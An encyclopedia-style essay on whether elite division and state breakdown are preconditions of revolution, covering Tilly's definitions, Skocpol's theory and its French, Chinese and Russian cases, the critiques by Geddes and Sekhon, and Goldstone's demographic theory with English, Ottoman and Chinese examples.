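# Elite division and state breakdown as preconditions of revolution

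## What counts as a revolution, a ruling elite and a split

A revolution, in the broad sense, is a forcible change in who controls a state, in which large parts of the population take sides. Historians and social scientists have studied revolutions since the eighteenth century, and much of their work concerns why some uprisings bring down a government when most do not. Many scholars argue that governments fall when the people who run them turn on one another, or when the state itself stops working. These scholars have come to doubt the more obvious explanation, popular misery.

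Researchers look to elites and the state because grievances are common and successful revolutions are rare. In *France, Russia, China* (1976), the sociologist Theda Skocpol observed that peasants under landlords and royal officials always had cause to rebel, and often did, yet only a handful of those states succumbed to social revolution. She borrowed a phrase from the historian Christopher Lasch, "not oppression, but weakness, breeds revolution", and looked for that weakness in states under military pressure from abroad. Lawson (2015), in *Within and Beyond the ‘Fourth Generation’ of Revolutionary Theory*, quotes Rod Aya's argument that grievances explain revolutions no better than oxygen explains fires. Lawson summarizes recent theory as holding that no revolution can succeed if the state does its basic work, the army and police hold together, and the elite stays united and loyal.

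That is a strong claim. How strong depends on what "revolution", "elite" and "united" mean, and scholars use all three loosely.

### Revolution, rebellion and coup

The narrowest definition in wide use is Skocpol's. She defines a social revolution as a rapid, basic change in both a country's state and its class structure, partly carried through by revolt from below. Beck, in *Revolutions Against the State*, a survey of the field, considers this the most influential definition. Very few cases meet it, and the clearest are France from 1789, Russia in 1917 and China from 1911 to 1949. A rebellion involves revolt from below but doesn't transform the state and class structure. A political revolution changes the state but leaves the class structure roughly as it was.

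Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled a worldwide list of coups, define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by any elite within the state apparatus, civilians included, to unseat the chief executive. They did not count the Argentine military's removal of President Frondizi's cabinet in 1959, because Frondizi stayed in office. They count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days.

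The sociologist Charles Tilly preferred a definition broad enough to include most violent transfers of power. His *European Revolutions, 1492–1992* defines a revolution as a forcible transfer of power over a state in which at least two blocs make incompatible claims to rule and a significant part of the population goes along with each. The new rulers must also last about a month, and the smaller bloc must control at least one major region or branch of the state. Whether Eastern Europe had revolutions in 1989 depends on the definition used. It had several if an abrupt, popular change of rulers is enough, but none if they must resemble the revolutions of Robespierre or Lenin.

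Tilly (1978), in *From Mobilization to Revolution*, separates two things that the word "revolution" can mean: a revolutionary situation and a revolutionary outcome. In a revolutionary situation, rival claimants to the government each command real obedience. People who used to obey the old government defy its orders and pay taxes to a rival, supply men for the rival's army or feed the rival's officials. A revolutionary outcome occurs when one set of power holders displaces another.

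A revolutionary situation can occur without much of a revolutionary outcome, and vice versa. Rulers may crush a rival government after a year of civil war, in which case there was a situation but no outcome. A coup involves a serious split among the rulers but displaces few people. Tilly also allowed for a "silent revolution", in which the old rulers gradually lose their positions without anyone setting up a rival government, though he was not sure that any had happened. The great revolutions involve a large degree of both situation and outcome.

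How does a second claimant to rule arise? Tilly listed four ways:

- One state tries to subordinate another.
- A subordinate territory declares itself sovereign, as Lithuania did inside the Soviet Union in 1990.
- Outsiders with no share in power organise and take over part of the government.
- The existing rulers break into rival blocs, often with outsiders as allies.

He thought revolution usually came about through a split among the rulers, and that outsiders rarely if ever achieved it by themselves. This is an early version of the thesis that revolution needs a divided elite.

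Tilly's definition of a revolutionary situation already includes a split, because it requires two claimants to rule. He gave three immediate causes for such a situation (rival claimants appear, people commit themselves to the rivals, and the rulers cannot or will not suppress them) and admitted that the list was tautologically true. If any rival government counts as a "split", then "no revolution without a split" is also true by definition. The thesis is an empirical claim only if "split" means a division among the people already in charge that can be observed separately from the revolt.

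### The ruling elite and the ladder of division

The ruling elite consists of the people who hold the top posts in the state, army, economy and church, and whose cooperation the government needs in order to act. Cooperation is the important part, so the elite includes a finance minister and a banker whose refusal to lend would stop the payroll, but probably not a famous novelist.

Others have defined the ruling elite more broadly. In *The Anatomy of Revolution*, a comparison of the English, American, French and Russian revolutions, Brinton (1938) included politicians, senior civil servants, bankers, great landowners, officers, priests and perhaps some intellectuals, though he conceded that this might be too broad. A broader definition makes it easier to find a split. Brinton, for example, treats Tolstoy as a member of the Russian ruling class who went over to the other side. On the narrower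 definition, Tolstoy was an eminent critic, and his change of heart did not divide the people whose orders mattered.

Division also comes in degrees. It helps to picture a ladder with four rungs.

| Rung | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy disagreement | Members of the elite quarrel over what to do, and go on carrying out orders | Russian high society in 1916, where, in Brinton's account, it was the fashion to ridicule the Tsar |
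| Blocked government | Part of the elite uses its position to stop the government from acting | Landed classes that obstructed tax reform in the agrarian states Skocpol studied |
| Defection | Officials, officers or soldiers refuse to go on serving, and either join the opponents or stand aside | Troops who deserted in the first clashes of the revolutions Brinton compared |
| Rival armed governments | Parts of the elite each command forces and claim to be the state | The English gentry after 1640, which Tilly describes as splitting into Roundheads and Cavaliers |

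Even very stable governments have policy disagreements, so "split" is best kept for the upper three rungs, where there is open conflict within the elite over who governs or how. Tilly suggested judging the depth of a split by how much repression and how many concessions it would take to close it. A king might resolve a dispute over a blocked tax by granting some offices and making a promise. At the far end, the split is irrevocable. Tilly added that the judgement should rest on what people could have known at the time, since it is easy to see that a quarrel was fatal once the government is gone.

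Defection can happen even when the elite is united. Conscripts who refuse to fire have defected, but they are not part of the elite, and their generals may still fully agree with the cabinet. Defection also bears directly on whether power changes hands. *Charles Tilly’s Revolutionary Process Theory*, a textbook summary, lists four causes of revolutionary outcomes from Tilly's later work, including the defection of insiders and the neutralisation or defection of the regime's armed forces.

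State breakdown is distinct from an elite split. It occurs when the central government loses its capacity to tax, administer and use force. Elite division can cause it, but so can defeat in war. Tilly notes that military defeat and then bankruptcy helped break down the Russian state in both 1905 and 1917. An elite might stay united after the state has stopped functioning, or stay divided for decades while the state still collects taxes.

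An invented case shows why the rungs matter. Suppose that the great landowners of a kingdom refuse for three years to approve a new tax, and the king cannot pay the garrison of his capital. A bread riot breaks out, the unpaid soldiers do nothing, and the crowd takes the palace within a week. Every minister and general stands by the king until the palace falls, and most of them offer their services to the new government the next day. If "split" means blocked government, the revolt succeeded because the elite had split, since the landowners' refusal came first and left the soldiers unwilling to fight. But if it means defection by the elite, the split did not cause the revolt's success, because the ministers and generals changed sides only after the crowd had won. Two historians who agreed on every fact could therefore disagree about whether the theory is true of this kingdom, if one used the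 second rung and the other the third.

### Necessary, sufficient, or merely earlier

A necessary condition is one without which the outcome never occurs, and a sufficient condition is one that the outcome always follows. The boldest claim about elites is that a split is necessary, meaning that no revolt succeeds unless the ruling elite has split. A single well-documented exception would refute it. Hardly anyone claims that a split is sufficient. In *The Collapse of the Second International* (1915), Lenin held that revolution is impossible without a revolutionary situation, by which he meant a crisis among the rulers together with worsening hardship and growing mass activity. (Tilly uses the phrase differently.) Lenin added that many such situations do not lead to revolution, and named Germany in the 1860s and Russia in 1859–61 and 1879–80 as examples.

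Tilly similarly thought that sweeping transfers of power require deep revolutionary situations, but that such situations often end with the old rulers still in place. In his later book he rejected the search for universal conditions, arguing that revolutions are less like eclipses than like traffic jams. Fog may be enough to cause a jam on one road, a stalled car on another and an open drawbridge on a third. Each of these causes works in a regular way that can be studied, but no single list of conditions fits every traffic jam and nothing else.

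If he is right, the sensible claim about elite division is the weaker one that a split makes a revolt more likely to succeed. For example, if revolts succeeded four times in ten when the elite had split and once in ten when it had not, a split would be neither necessary nor sufficient for success, but it would still matter a great deal.

A condition can also be necessary but explain very little, as with oxygen and fire. Aya's remark was aimed at theories of grievance, but it applies equally to theories of elite division if elites are nearly always divided, as they are under the loosest definition of a split.

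This is one reason why finding a split before a revolution does not show that the split caused it. Anyone who starts from a revolution and reads backwards will find quarrels at court, because courts have quarrels whether or not a revolution follows. Tilly made this complaint about a rival theory, which holds that revolutions follow when a long improvement in living standards gives way to a sharp decline. Its supporters began with the revolution, searched for recent hardship, then searched further back for better times. This method nearly always finds a fit, so it does not test the theory. Brinton's book has the same weakness. He chose four successful revolutions and found the ruling class "divided and inept" in all of them, with America as a partial exception. He insisted that this was more than hindsight and said that his conclusions covered only those four cases, but he did not examine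 equally divided ruling classes that survived.

The remedy is to study cases where revolution failed or never took place. Jeff Goodwin's *No Other Way Out*, on the revolutionary movements of the Cold War, opens with a call from William Lipsky to examine both. Skocpol did some of this by comparing her three successful revolutions with Japan and Germany, which modernised without social revolution, and with the failed revolutions in Prussia in 1848 and Russia in 1905.

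Even a good comparison leaves two other possibilities open. One event may cause both the split and the revolt. A lost war, for example, can turn generals against ministers and bring angry veterans into the streets in the same month. Or the revolt may cause the split, if powerful people see it coming and disagree about whether to shoot or bargain. The split would then come before the revolt's victory even though the revolt caused it.

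### Older versions of the idea

In book VIII of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates say that all political change begins in divisions of the governing power, and that "a government which is united, however small, cannot be moved". He thus treats division as necessary for any political change. The division he has in mind is between the rulers and the auxiliaries, who are the soldiers of his ideal city, or within either group. In a passage reprinted by Classical Wisdom, Aristotle traces a change of constitution at Syracuse to a love-quarrel between two young men in the government, each of whom drew other members of the ruling class to his side. Lenin gave the idea its best-known modern form. He wrote that it is usually not enough for the lower classes not to want to live in the old way. The upper classes must also be "unable" to, and their crisis must open a fissure through which popular anger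 can burst. He also insisted that no government falls unless someone topples it. Brinton stressed morale. The ruling classes he studied had lost faith in their right to rule, used force late and badly, and in some cases joined their enemies. He thought it "almost safe to say" that no government is likely to fall until it can no longer make proper use of its soldiers and police.

Plato, Lenin and Brinton offer different theories. In Plato's, the rulers fight each other. In Lenin's, they cannot carry on as before. In Brinton's, they have stopped believing in themselves, which may involve no open conflict.

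Textbooks usually sort the modern theories into generations, a scheme that goes back to the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In Lawson's version, the first generation, which wrote between the wars and includes Brinton, described the typical stages of a revolution. The second, in the 1960s, explained revolutions through modernisation and frustrated expectations. The third, which includes Skocpol, explained them through the structure of states and classes, and the fourth combines many causes and gives more weight to ideas, leadership and foreign influence. Scholars disagree about whether there is a fifth. Korotayev, Grinin and colleagues (2024), in *The Fifth Generation of Revolution Studies. Part I*, say that it has arrived. They report that Jamie Allinson thinks it has come and gone, that Benjamin Abrams thinks it has yet to come, and that Goldstone thinks the fourth is only now taking clear shape.

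Beck rejects the division of scholarship into generations, arguing that scholars in any decade disagreed more than it suggests. In 1938, the year of Brinton's book, Roger Merriman was already offering the sort of structural theory that the scheme dates to forty years later. Beck prefers eight "schemas", or ways of thinking, that go in and out of fashion without disappearing. Korotayev and colleagues reply that the generations, though rough, track real changes in the kinds of revolution that scholars had available to study. On divided elites, Beck's argument is stronger. The idea is more than two thousand years older than the first generation, and it appears in Brinton, Tilly, Skocpol and the newest work.

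## Skocpol's theory of state collapse under foreign pressure

Skocpol's version of the idea has been the most influential. Beck compared the main reviews of research on revolutions and found that state-centred theory, the approach she made famous, was the only theme they all covered. She set out her theory in a 1976 article and then at length in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979).

Skocpol argued that a social revolution happens when three developments coincide. The central administration and army collapse or stop functioning, peasants rebel across much of the country, and organised radicals from the margins of the elite compete to take over what is left of the state. In her view, none of these alone could have transformed France, Russia or China. Peasants in Russia and China had risen in huge numbers for centuries without changing the social order. The radicals were too few to cause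 a crisis themselves, and got their chance only after the state had broken down and the countryside was in revolt. She held that nobody planned these revolutions and that societies "backed into" them, a claim she had to reconsider for Iran in a 1982 article.

Most of the explanatory work therefore falls on the breakdown of the state.

### Why officials and landowners pull apart

The theory covers societies that Skocpol called agrarian bureaucracies. Most of the people are peasants, and what they produce supports a central state and a class of large landowners. The state has a monarch, an army and a partly professional civil service. The landowners also hold a good deal of authority over local life. Her examples were China, Russia, France, Prussia, Austria, Spain, Japan and Turkey.

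The state and the landlords need each other. The state cannot afford enough officials to reach every village, so it collects taxes and labour through the landlords, or at least with their cooperation. The landlords need the state's soldiers to make peasants pay their rents and dues. But they are also rivals, because both draw on the same harvest.

Foreign competition turns this rivalry into a crisis. A state facing a richer enemy with a better army has to find much more money for ships and regiments. The peasants can pay only so much, and the landowners hold most of the remaining wealth. Officials who want to save the state therefore have to attack the privileges of the class that helps them govern the countryside. In the eighteenth century, England's growing commerce forced its European rivals to spend more. The industrialising powers put similar pressure on the Asian states they had not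 colonised in the nineteenth century.

Skocpol argued that career officials who live on their salaries can push through reforms that hurt landowners if they fill the upper and middle ranks of the civil service. If landowners hold those posts, they can block reform from inside. She rejected the view that the officials' ability or values explained whether reform succeeded. The Tsar's civil service was notorious for corruption and inefficiency, yet it carried out the emancipation of the serfs, and Japan's reformers transformed their country in the name of traditional authority.

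### France, 1787–89

Eighteenth-century France competed with Austria and Prussia on land and with Britain at sea. Between 1740 and 1783 it fought in three general European wars, in which it strained its finances to the limit and lost colonies in America and India.

The French king was absolute in theory, but he had to deal with the parlements, which were high courts of appeal. Earlier kings had sold the judgeships to raise money, so the judges owned their posts, and the king could not dismiss, transfer or promote them. The judges were wealthy and typically owned rural estates, and their courts upheld seigneurial dues, the payments peasants owed to the local lord. Throughout the century they obstructed attempts to spread taxes more evenly.

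France's support for the American rebels finally left the treasury without financiers willing to lend, and the king's ministers once again proposed to reform taxation. In 1787 Calonne, the finance minister, tried to bypass the parlements by summoning an Assembly of Notables, a hand-picked body drawn mainly from the privileged, who used it as another platform for resistance. His successor, Brienne, then tried to override the parlements. The upper classes defied him, people demonstrated in the streets, and the army's officers were unwilling to direct the suppression of the demonstrators.

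Skocpol thought the officers' reluctance was crucial because it turned a shortage of money into a general loss of authority. The officers had many grievances against the Crown and one another, but she thought it more important that nearly all of them came from privileged families and sided with the parlements. She cited Katharine Chorley's comparative study of armies in support.

The king gave way and agreed to call the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had last met in 1614. The privileged had led a broad coalition against the Crown, but once they had won, it split, with nobles against commoners and rich against poor. By then the Crown had no reliable force to restore order.

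Discipline then broke down among ordinary French soldiers. They lodged with civilians, and those from the countryside went home in summer to help with the harvest. Many of the Gardes Françaises, a regiment stationed in Paris, had married working-class Parisian women, and in July 1789 the regiment joined the revolution. In the provinces, the intendants, the king's chief administrators, abandoned their posts.

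Peasants had started rioting over bread that spring, after a harsh winter and an industrial slump. Skocpol agreed with the historian Norman Hampson that there would have been widespread riots in 1789 whatever happened in politics. But the collapse of authority let the rioters go much further than usual. French peasants owned about a third of the land and largely ran their own village affairs, so they could organise without their lord. The lord, however, relied on centrally controlled troops to enforce his dues. With no troops to stop them, villagers attacked the whole system of dues and went after the lords' title deeds rather than their valuables.

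The radicals who eventually took power, including the Jacobins, were mostly provincial lawyers, professionals and minor officials. Such men did much of the work of government but could not reach the higher offices because they lacked noble birth or the money to buy a post. Later theorists would call them a counter-elite.

France is the best case for the thesis that elites divide before the people revolt. The privileged blocked the government in 1787, the officers defected in 1788, and the great peasant revolt came in 1789. But crowds were already in the streets when Brienne's plan failed, so ordinary people took part in the elite's quarrel almost from the start.

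### China, 1911

Chinese landowners gained their hold over the state later than the French did, and as a result of a popular revolt. The Manchu dynasty could not put down the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64 on its own, so the gentry (the educated landowning class) raised militias and regional armies to do it. They then kept powers that had belonged to the central government, including the right to collect and allocate various taxes. Skocpol thought the dynasty might have coped with the foreign powers if it had met them at the height of its strength in the early eighteenth century, rather than just after the rebellion. From 1895, the indemnity for a lost war with Japan, interest on foreign loans and military spending together wrecked the budget.

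Reform further weakened the government in Peking. After 1900 the government set up modern army units, new provincial offices and representative assemblies, partly as a counterweight to the gentry, but the gentry took them over. In 1911 the government decided to buy up a railway in Sichuan in which the local gentry had invested heavily. Their protest grew into an uprising, and military governors and assembly leaders declared one province after another independent.

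The imperial state was gone, but nearly forty years passed before the social revolution was complete. Skocpol attributed the delay to the peasants' position. Chinese villagers belonged to wider market communities in which the gentry controlled the militia and poor relief, so settled peasants had little room to organise against their landlords. When order broke down, the poorest left home and often became bandits. After the Nationalist government drove the Communists out of the cities from 1927, they allied with such bandits in the mountains. Only after 1937 did the party have the secure territory and army it needed to protect villagers from landlords while the villagers seized the land.

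China suggests that a divided elite is not sufficient for social revolution. In 1911 the elite split deeply and the state collapsed, but landlords kept their land for decades. *Skocpol on the Chinese Revolution* (2014) argues that even Skocpol's full list of conditions was not enough. It draws on Lucien Bianco, who stressed the Communists' organisation and strategy, and concludes that events could have turned out differently.

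### Russia, 1905 and 1917

Russia was also an agrarian bureaucracy, and its peasants, like those in France, largely ran their own village affairs. But its landowners did not control the civil service. Skocpol relied on a study by the historian Walter Pintner, who found that by the 1850s career officials with little other income staffed the administration in the capital and the provinces. They were the sons of nobles with few ties to the land, or of other government employees. When the Tsar freed the serfs in 1861 and assigned them land that legally belonged to the nobility, these officials carried out his orders. From the 1890s the government also promoted heavy industry with considerable success. Skocpol thought Russia might have followed Germany's path to industrialisation if it had been able to stay out of the First World War.

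Skocpol thought Russia could not have stayed neutral in the First World War, because it depended on Western loans and was an established part of the European state system, and the war drew in all the great powers. Russia then had to fight Germany with inferior equipment and under blockade. Defeat paralysed the administration and broke up the army.

Comparing Russia's 1905 revolution with 1917 shows how much depended on the army. Many of the same groups took part in both years, with the same grievances. The elite was also divided in 1905, and *The Politics of Rural Russia 1905–1914*, a collection of historical studies, counts disaffection among the landed nobility as a significant factor in that revolution. The government survived even though it faced elite opposition, peasant revolt and military defeat within a single year.

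Skocpol attributed the tsarist regime's survival in 1905 to the limited and distant nature of the 1904–05 war against Japan, and to the government's quick peace once Russia had clearly lost. To buy time, the government issued the October Manifesto, liberal concessions that it later largely withdrew. It could then bring troops back from the Far East to put down the revolt. In 1917, by contrast, Russia was still at war, and the city garrisons consisted of war-weary men and new recruits who would not suppress the risings. Peasants seized the estates from the spring onwards. The historian William Henry Chamberlin, whose figures Skocpol used, listed 4,954 rural disturbances against landlords that year, and only 770 against richer peasants, the government and the clergy combined.

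Summaries of the theory often leave out this difference. *Were These Revolutions Necessary?*, a review in the New York Review of Books, reported Skocpol as arguing that the old monarchies collapsed because their landlords refused to accept reform. In her 1976 article, however, she said that built-in obstacles to raising resources helped to explain the breakdown in "two cases out of three". The confusion comes partly from her book, where the chapter *Old-Regime States in Crisis* describes all three monarchies as caught between foreign powers and domestic class structures. But the chapter names two domestic constraints, the landed classes and the agrarian economy, and in Russia the backward economy was the more important one.

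In Skocpol's theory, a state can thus break down under moderate foreign pressure if its landowners stop it from responding, or under overwhelming pressure even if they have not obstructed it at all. In both cases, breakdown leads to social revolution, so breakdown is the necessary condition for revolution, and obstruction by the elite is only one cause of breakdown.

Russian officials and members of the upper classes did lose patience with Nicholas II as the war went badly, and they criticised him in public. If open disaffection counts as a split, the elite split before the revolution of 1917. But the failing war had turned both politicians and soldiers against him, so it plausibly caused both the elite's quarrel and the army's mutiny. The split may therefore have come before the government's fall without causing it.

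### Japan and Prussia as contrasts

Japan came under the same kind of pressure as China in the nineteenth century and did not have a social revolution. Skocpol thought this was because its officials, like Russia's, were largely separate from the landowners. She cited the sociologist Ellen Kay Trimberger, who argued that the men behind Japan's Meiji reforms of the 1860s could respond effectively because they were bureaucrats with no economic interests of their own to protect. They abolished old privileges and built a modern army and industry from above.

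When revolution broke out in Prussia in 1848, the king hesitated for a year to use his army against the crowds. A French king in the same position had lost his throne, but the Prussian monarchy survived. To explain this, Skocpol pointed to the great estates east of the river Elbe, where landlords or their agents supervised the labourers every day. There was no general peasant rising on these estates. They also supplied the army's officers and men, and the army stayed loyal and crushed the German revolutions in 1849–50.

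Prussia is also a difficult case for Skocpol, because the officers who led this army were landowners, the Junkers, so landowners inside the state do not always obstruct it. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, summarising the 1979 book, reports Skocpol's explanation that in the decades around 1800 the Prussian landowners lacked the independent economic base needed to block reform. If so, one has to ask both whether landowners held office and whether they were strong enough economically to defy the king. The second question is much harder to answer without knowing what happened next.

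### How much can a handful of cases prove?

Skocpol said she was following rules for identifying causes that the philosopher John Stuart Mill published in 1843. One is the method of agreement, in which a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the one earlier circumstance they all share. Another is the method of difference, in which the researcher compares a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it and differs in only one other respect.

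Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, explains why these rules rarely suit history. They work only if an outcome has a single possible cause, if that cause always produces it, and if the researcher classifies every case correctly. The method of difference also requires near-identical cases, which historians cannot create the way chemists can. France and Japan, for example, differed in many ways besides who staffed the civil service.

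Skocpol's own cases do not fit Mill's method of agreement. Landowners blocked reform in France and China but not in Russia, and peasants rebelled on their own in France and Russia but not in China. Applied strictly, the method would therefore rule out both landlord obstruction and independent peasant revolt as causes. Sekhon quotes the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who said that applying Mill's principles "would seem to falsify" her theory, though he still found her analysis compelling. Sekhon also quotes Goldstone, who thought it extremely unfortunate that she had called her method Mill's, since in practice she departed from it.

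Goldstone's view seems right. Skocpol's work is persuasive where it traces each crisis step by step, for example from the failure of French credit to the disobedience of the officers. This evidence does not depend on Mill's rules, and readers can check each step against the historical record, but it does not show how often the same steps occur without leading to revolution.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined Skocpol's claim that foreign pressure sets off the crisis. She accepted that Skocpol had used contrasting cases to test two other links in her argument, the landowners' power to obstruct and the peasants' ability to revolt, but Skocpol had offered none for this one. Geddes pointed out that late eighteenth-century France was arguably the most powerful country in the world, and its neighbours had more to fear than it did. If France counts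 as threatened, so do many countries that never had a revolution.

Geddes chose nine Spanish American countries for her test: Mexico, Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia and Paraguay. In all nine, landowners had their own wealth and a share of power, and many peasants lived in self-governing villages. She counted a country as threatened if it lost a war and was invaded or lost territory, and then looked for a social revolution within twenty years. Sekhon later estimated the number of twenty-year periods with neither a defeat nor a revolution, which Geddes had not counted.

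| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat, with invasion or loss of territory | 1 (Bolivia, defeated in 1935, revolution in 1952) | 7 |
| No such defeat in the previous twenty years | 2 (Mexico in 1910, Nicaragua in 1979) | About 34, on Sekhon's most cautious count |

Geddes concluded that a broader range of cases would have led Skocpol to different findings. The seven defeats without a revolution rule out the idea that defeat is sufficient for revolution, even in countries with the right social structure. The two revolutions without a defeat, in Mexico and Nicaragua, are weaker evidence against Skocpol's theory. Geddes acknowledged that her threshold for foreign threat was higher than the pressure France faced in the late eighteenth century, so both countries may have faced enough pressure to fit the theory without losing a war.

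Sekhon replied that the same figures fit a weaker claim, that defeat makes revolution more likely. A revolution followed one defeat in eight, but occurred in only about one in eighteen of the other periods. With a less cautious count of those periods, the second rate falls to about one in thirty-four. The difference is in the direction Skocpol's theory predicts, but there were only three revolutions. If they had fallen at random among the 44 periods in the table, at least one would have followed a defeat about 46 per cent of the time.

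The nine countries also may not provide a fair test. Geddes did not check whether officials in the defeated countries tried to tax the landowners, the step that links foreign pressure to elite division in Skocpol's theory. In a footnote she suggested that the best evidence of the villages' independence was that revolutions had occurred in several of these countries, which comes close to inferring the cause from its effect. Skocpol had also limited her theory to states that did not depend economically on a few industrial giants, a condition that much of Latin America arguably failed to meet.

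What happened in Paraguay matters to Skocpol's theory even if she only wanted to explain three revolutions. A claim about what caused the French Revolution is also a claim about what would have happened without that cause, and the main evidence for that comes from other countries. The article *Insights and Pitfalls* explains why selection bias should concern even researchers who do not care whether their findings generalise.

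The test also implies, though neither Geddes nor Sekhon says so, that a country can go a very long time without revolution even when its elite is able to block the government. Geddes chose countries whose landowners were in a position to obstruct the state, and on her account they stayed in that position from the nineteenth century until well into the twentieth. The nine countries had three social revolutions between them in that period.

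### The objection about ideas

The historian William Sewell admired Skocpol's book but thought it treated ideology inadequately, as a set of blueprints that revolutionaries mostly fail to put into practice. In *Ideologies and social revolutions* (1994), he proposed treating ideology as something that belongs to a whole society, has no particular author, and shapes the society's institutions. On this view, a change in ideology can alter what a state or a social class is, as well as what people say about it.

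In *Cultural idioms and political ideologies in the revolutionary reconstruction of state power*, Skocpol (1994) conceded that she had treated ideology too briefly and had relied on the blueprint notion, but she thought Sewell's concept of ideology was too "anonymous". According to Quinn's summary in *First Responses*, she found an ideology that belongs to everyone and no one too broad a concept, and preferred ideas that identifiable people hold and use.

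Skocpol's original position is easier to defend for peasants than for elites. In 1789 French villagers rioted over bread and customary rights, much as their grandparents had, and she could reasonably say that a new opportunity mattered more than new beliefs. Landowners had an obvious material reason to resist Calonne's taxes in 1787. But their interests do not explain why the dispute ended two years later with an assembly that claimed to speak for a sovereign nation, since that claim endangered every inherited privilege, including their own.

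## Goldstone and Turchin on competition for elite posts

Revolutions and great rebellions tend to come in waves. One wave swept Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China in the mid-seventeenth century, and another swept Europe from the late eighteenth century into the nineteenth. Skocpol's theory does not explain this timing well, since states also fought expensive wars and quarrelled with their landowners in the calmer years between.

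Jack Goldstone, who studied under Skocpol at Harvard in the late 1970s, was looking for a cause that could disrupt state finances, the nobility and the labour market at the same time in several countries. Goldstone (2017), in *Demographic Structural Theory*, recalls that he found one by luck while working as a teaching assistant on a family demography course, which he took on only because another professor's back trouble had led to the cancellation of the class he was counting on. The course covered the American baby boom, which had crowded the universities and the job market, raised the government's costs and produced a surge of young people open to protest. He thought a longer period of population growth might do far more damage to a farming economy. After several weeks in the library, he concluded that population had grown substantially in the half century before every major revolution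 or rebellion between 1500 and 1900, and had hardly grown between about 1660 and 1760, when there were none in the regions he studied.

Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected the idea. By his account, Skocpol told him that people were not passive animals who rebelled under population pressure, and that the argument was so unconventional that no one would care. He narrowed the project to England and got his doctorate. He later applied the theory to France, the Ottoman Empire and China as well in *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991).

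### How population growth divides an elite

The mechanism Goldstone set out in *East and West in the Seventeenth Century* (1988) begins when population grows faster than harvests and prices rise. Early modern states raised most of their money from land taxes with fixed rates or old valuations, so their income lagged behind prices while the cost of feeding an army rose with them. Rulers looked for new taxes, and landowners resisted. Meanwhile a surplus of workers drove down wages, and many of the landless, a large share of them young, moved to the towns.

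Population growth also increased the number of people seeking elite posts. When the population was stable, few noble families had more than one surviving son, who took his father's place, but when it grew there were also younger sons who needed positions and daughters who needed dowries. Inflation added newcomers. Summarising Goldstone in *English Secular Cycles*, Alexander (2016) explains that business-minded landowners made windfall profits from rising land values and cheap labour, while those who had let their land on long leases saw their real income fall and often had to sell. The buyers then wanted the rank that went with the land. A government short of money could not create enough posts for everyone, so the claimants formed rival patronage networks and fought over the existing ones.

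The first step, from population to prices, was controversial. Many historians had blamed the inflation of 1500–1650 on silver from the Americas. Goldstone replied that the silver circulating in England grew by only about a third in the sixteenth century, while prices rose by several hundred per cent. After 1650 even more silver arrived, yet prices levelled off once populations stopped growing. He thought money changed hands faster as towns, markets and credit expanded, which let a modest stock of coin support much higher prices.

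### England before 1640

England's population rose from just over 2 million around 1520 to more than 5 million in 1640. Rents rose by 600 per cent in the century after the 1540s, but the landlords who assessed the land tax without pay rarely recorded the increase. Goldstone reports that assessments may have been 80 per cent of market value in the 1540s and were often 3 per cent or less by the end of the century. The assessors valued Lord Burghley, one of Elizabeth I's favourites, at a fortieth of his estimated worth.

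The Crown therefore paid for its wars by selling land. It held 25–30 per cent of England after seizing the monasteries in the 1530s, but only 5–10 per cent by 1600. It also sold titles and monopolies, and Charles I turned Ship Money, a wartime levy on ports, into an annual nationwide tax on land. By the late 1630s the Crown's creditors had a claim on half its ordinary revenue. When the Scots rebelled in 1637, the king could not afford to fight them. Goldstone stressed that the English as a whole were not overtaxed. The government's share of the country's wealth had shrunk, and its attempts to make up the difference had offended the people it most needed.

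Those people were also competing harder with one another. Between 1540 and 1640 the number of households claiming gentry status tripled while the population doubled. Staffordshire had 200 gentry families in 1583 and 1,100 by 1660. In Yorkshire more than one gentry family in four disappeared between 1603 and 1642, and others took their places. Enrolments at Oxford and Cambridge rose fivefold from the early sixteenth century to the middle of the seventeenth, and many graduates could not find the Church or government posts they had trained for. The peerage nearly tripled between 1600 and 1640. The historian Lawrence Stone, whose research Goldstone used heavily, blamed much of the peers' hostility to Charles I on the king's failure to "multiply jobs to keep pace with the increase of titles".

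Most of these families did not belong to the ruling elite in the strict sense. But England had no professional civil service, and the gentry collected its taxes and ran its counties as justices of the peace, so the king could not govern if too many of them refused to help.

Goldstone thought the crisis of 1640 was arguably less severe than the one Henry VIII caused by breaking with the pope. In his view, the difference was that the elite in 1640 could not agree on how to deal with the crisis or who should do it. The comparison is suggestive, but a century of religious change also separates the two dates. He stressed that supporters of the king and of Parliament came from the same regions and classes, and often from the same families. Competition for posts would produce that pattern, but so would sincere disagreement about religion.

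Better evidence comes from Norwich, then the largest provincial city in England. In *The Structure of Opportunity*, Bearman and Deane (1992) compared sons' occupations with their fathers', using a register of 7,654 men who became freemen between 1548 and 1689 and so gained the right to trade and take part in the city's politics. From 1548 to 1589, sons generally did better than their fathers, and the city was politically stable. From 1590 to 1639, the sons of the best-placed families fell sharply, and men from lower groups were blocked from rising. The occupational groups with the most blocked mobility were also the most likely to produce radical leaders, and much of the city's middle class backed Parliament in the civil war.

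That supports the link between frustrated ambition and revolt, but it is weaker evidence that population growth was the underlying cause. Bearman and Deane attributed the changes in Norwich largely to shifts in the cloth trade and the growth of London, which took business from local luxury crafts. They also criticised Goldstone for neglecting downward mobility. After 1640, almost 70 per cent of sons inherited their father's place in the ranking, yet politics remained unstable, so mobility cannot explain the later turmoil.

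### The Ottoman and Chinese cases

Goldstone's Ottoman cases are the Celali revolts, which began in Anatolia in the 1590s, and the later Balkan revolts. His Chinese cases are the fall of the Ming dynasty around 1644 and the Taiping Rebellion. In both empires Goldstone found fixed taxes and many candidates competing for elite posts. The first Ming emperor had his land-tax quotas carved in stone in 1385, and they did not change as the population grew. The number of men with the lowest examination degree rose perhaps twentyfold between 1400 and 1600, while the number allowed to pass the higher examinations grew slowly. Disappointed candidates joined urban protests and, often, peasant rebellions.

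Governments coped partly by rotating officials through the same posts more quickly. Between 1568 and 1574, 43 per cent of Ottoman district commanders held the same post for three years or more, but by 1632–41 only 11 per cent did. The Ming had fifty grand secretaries, the equivalent of prime ministers, in their last sixteen years.

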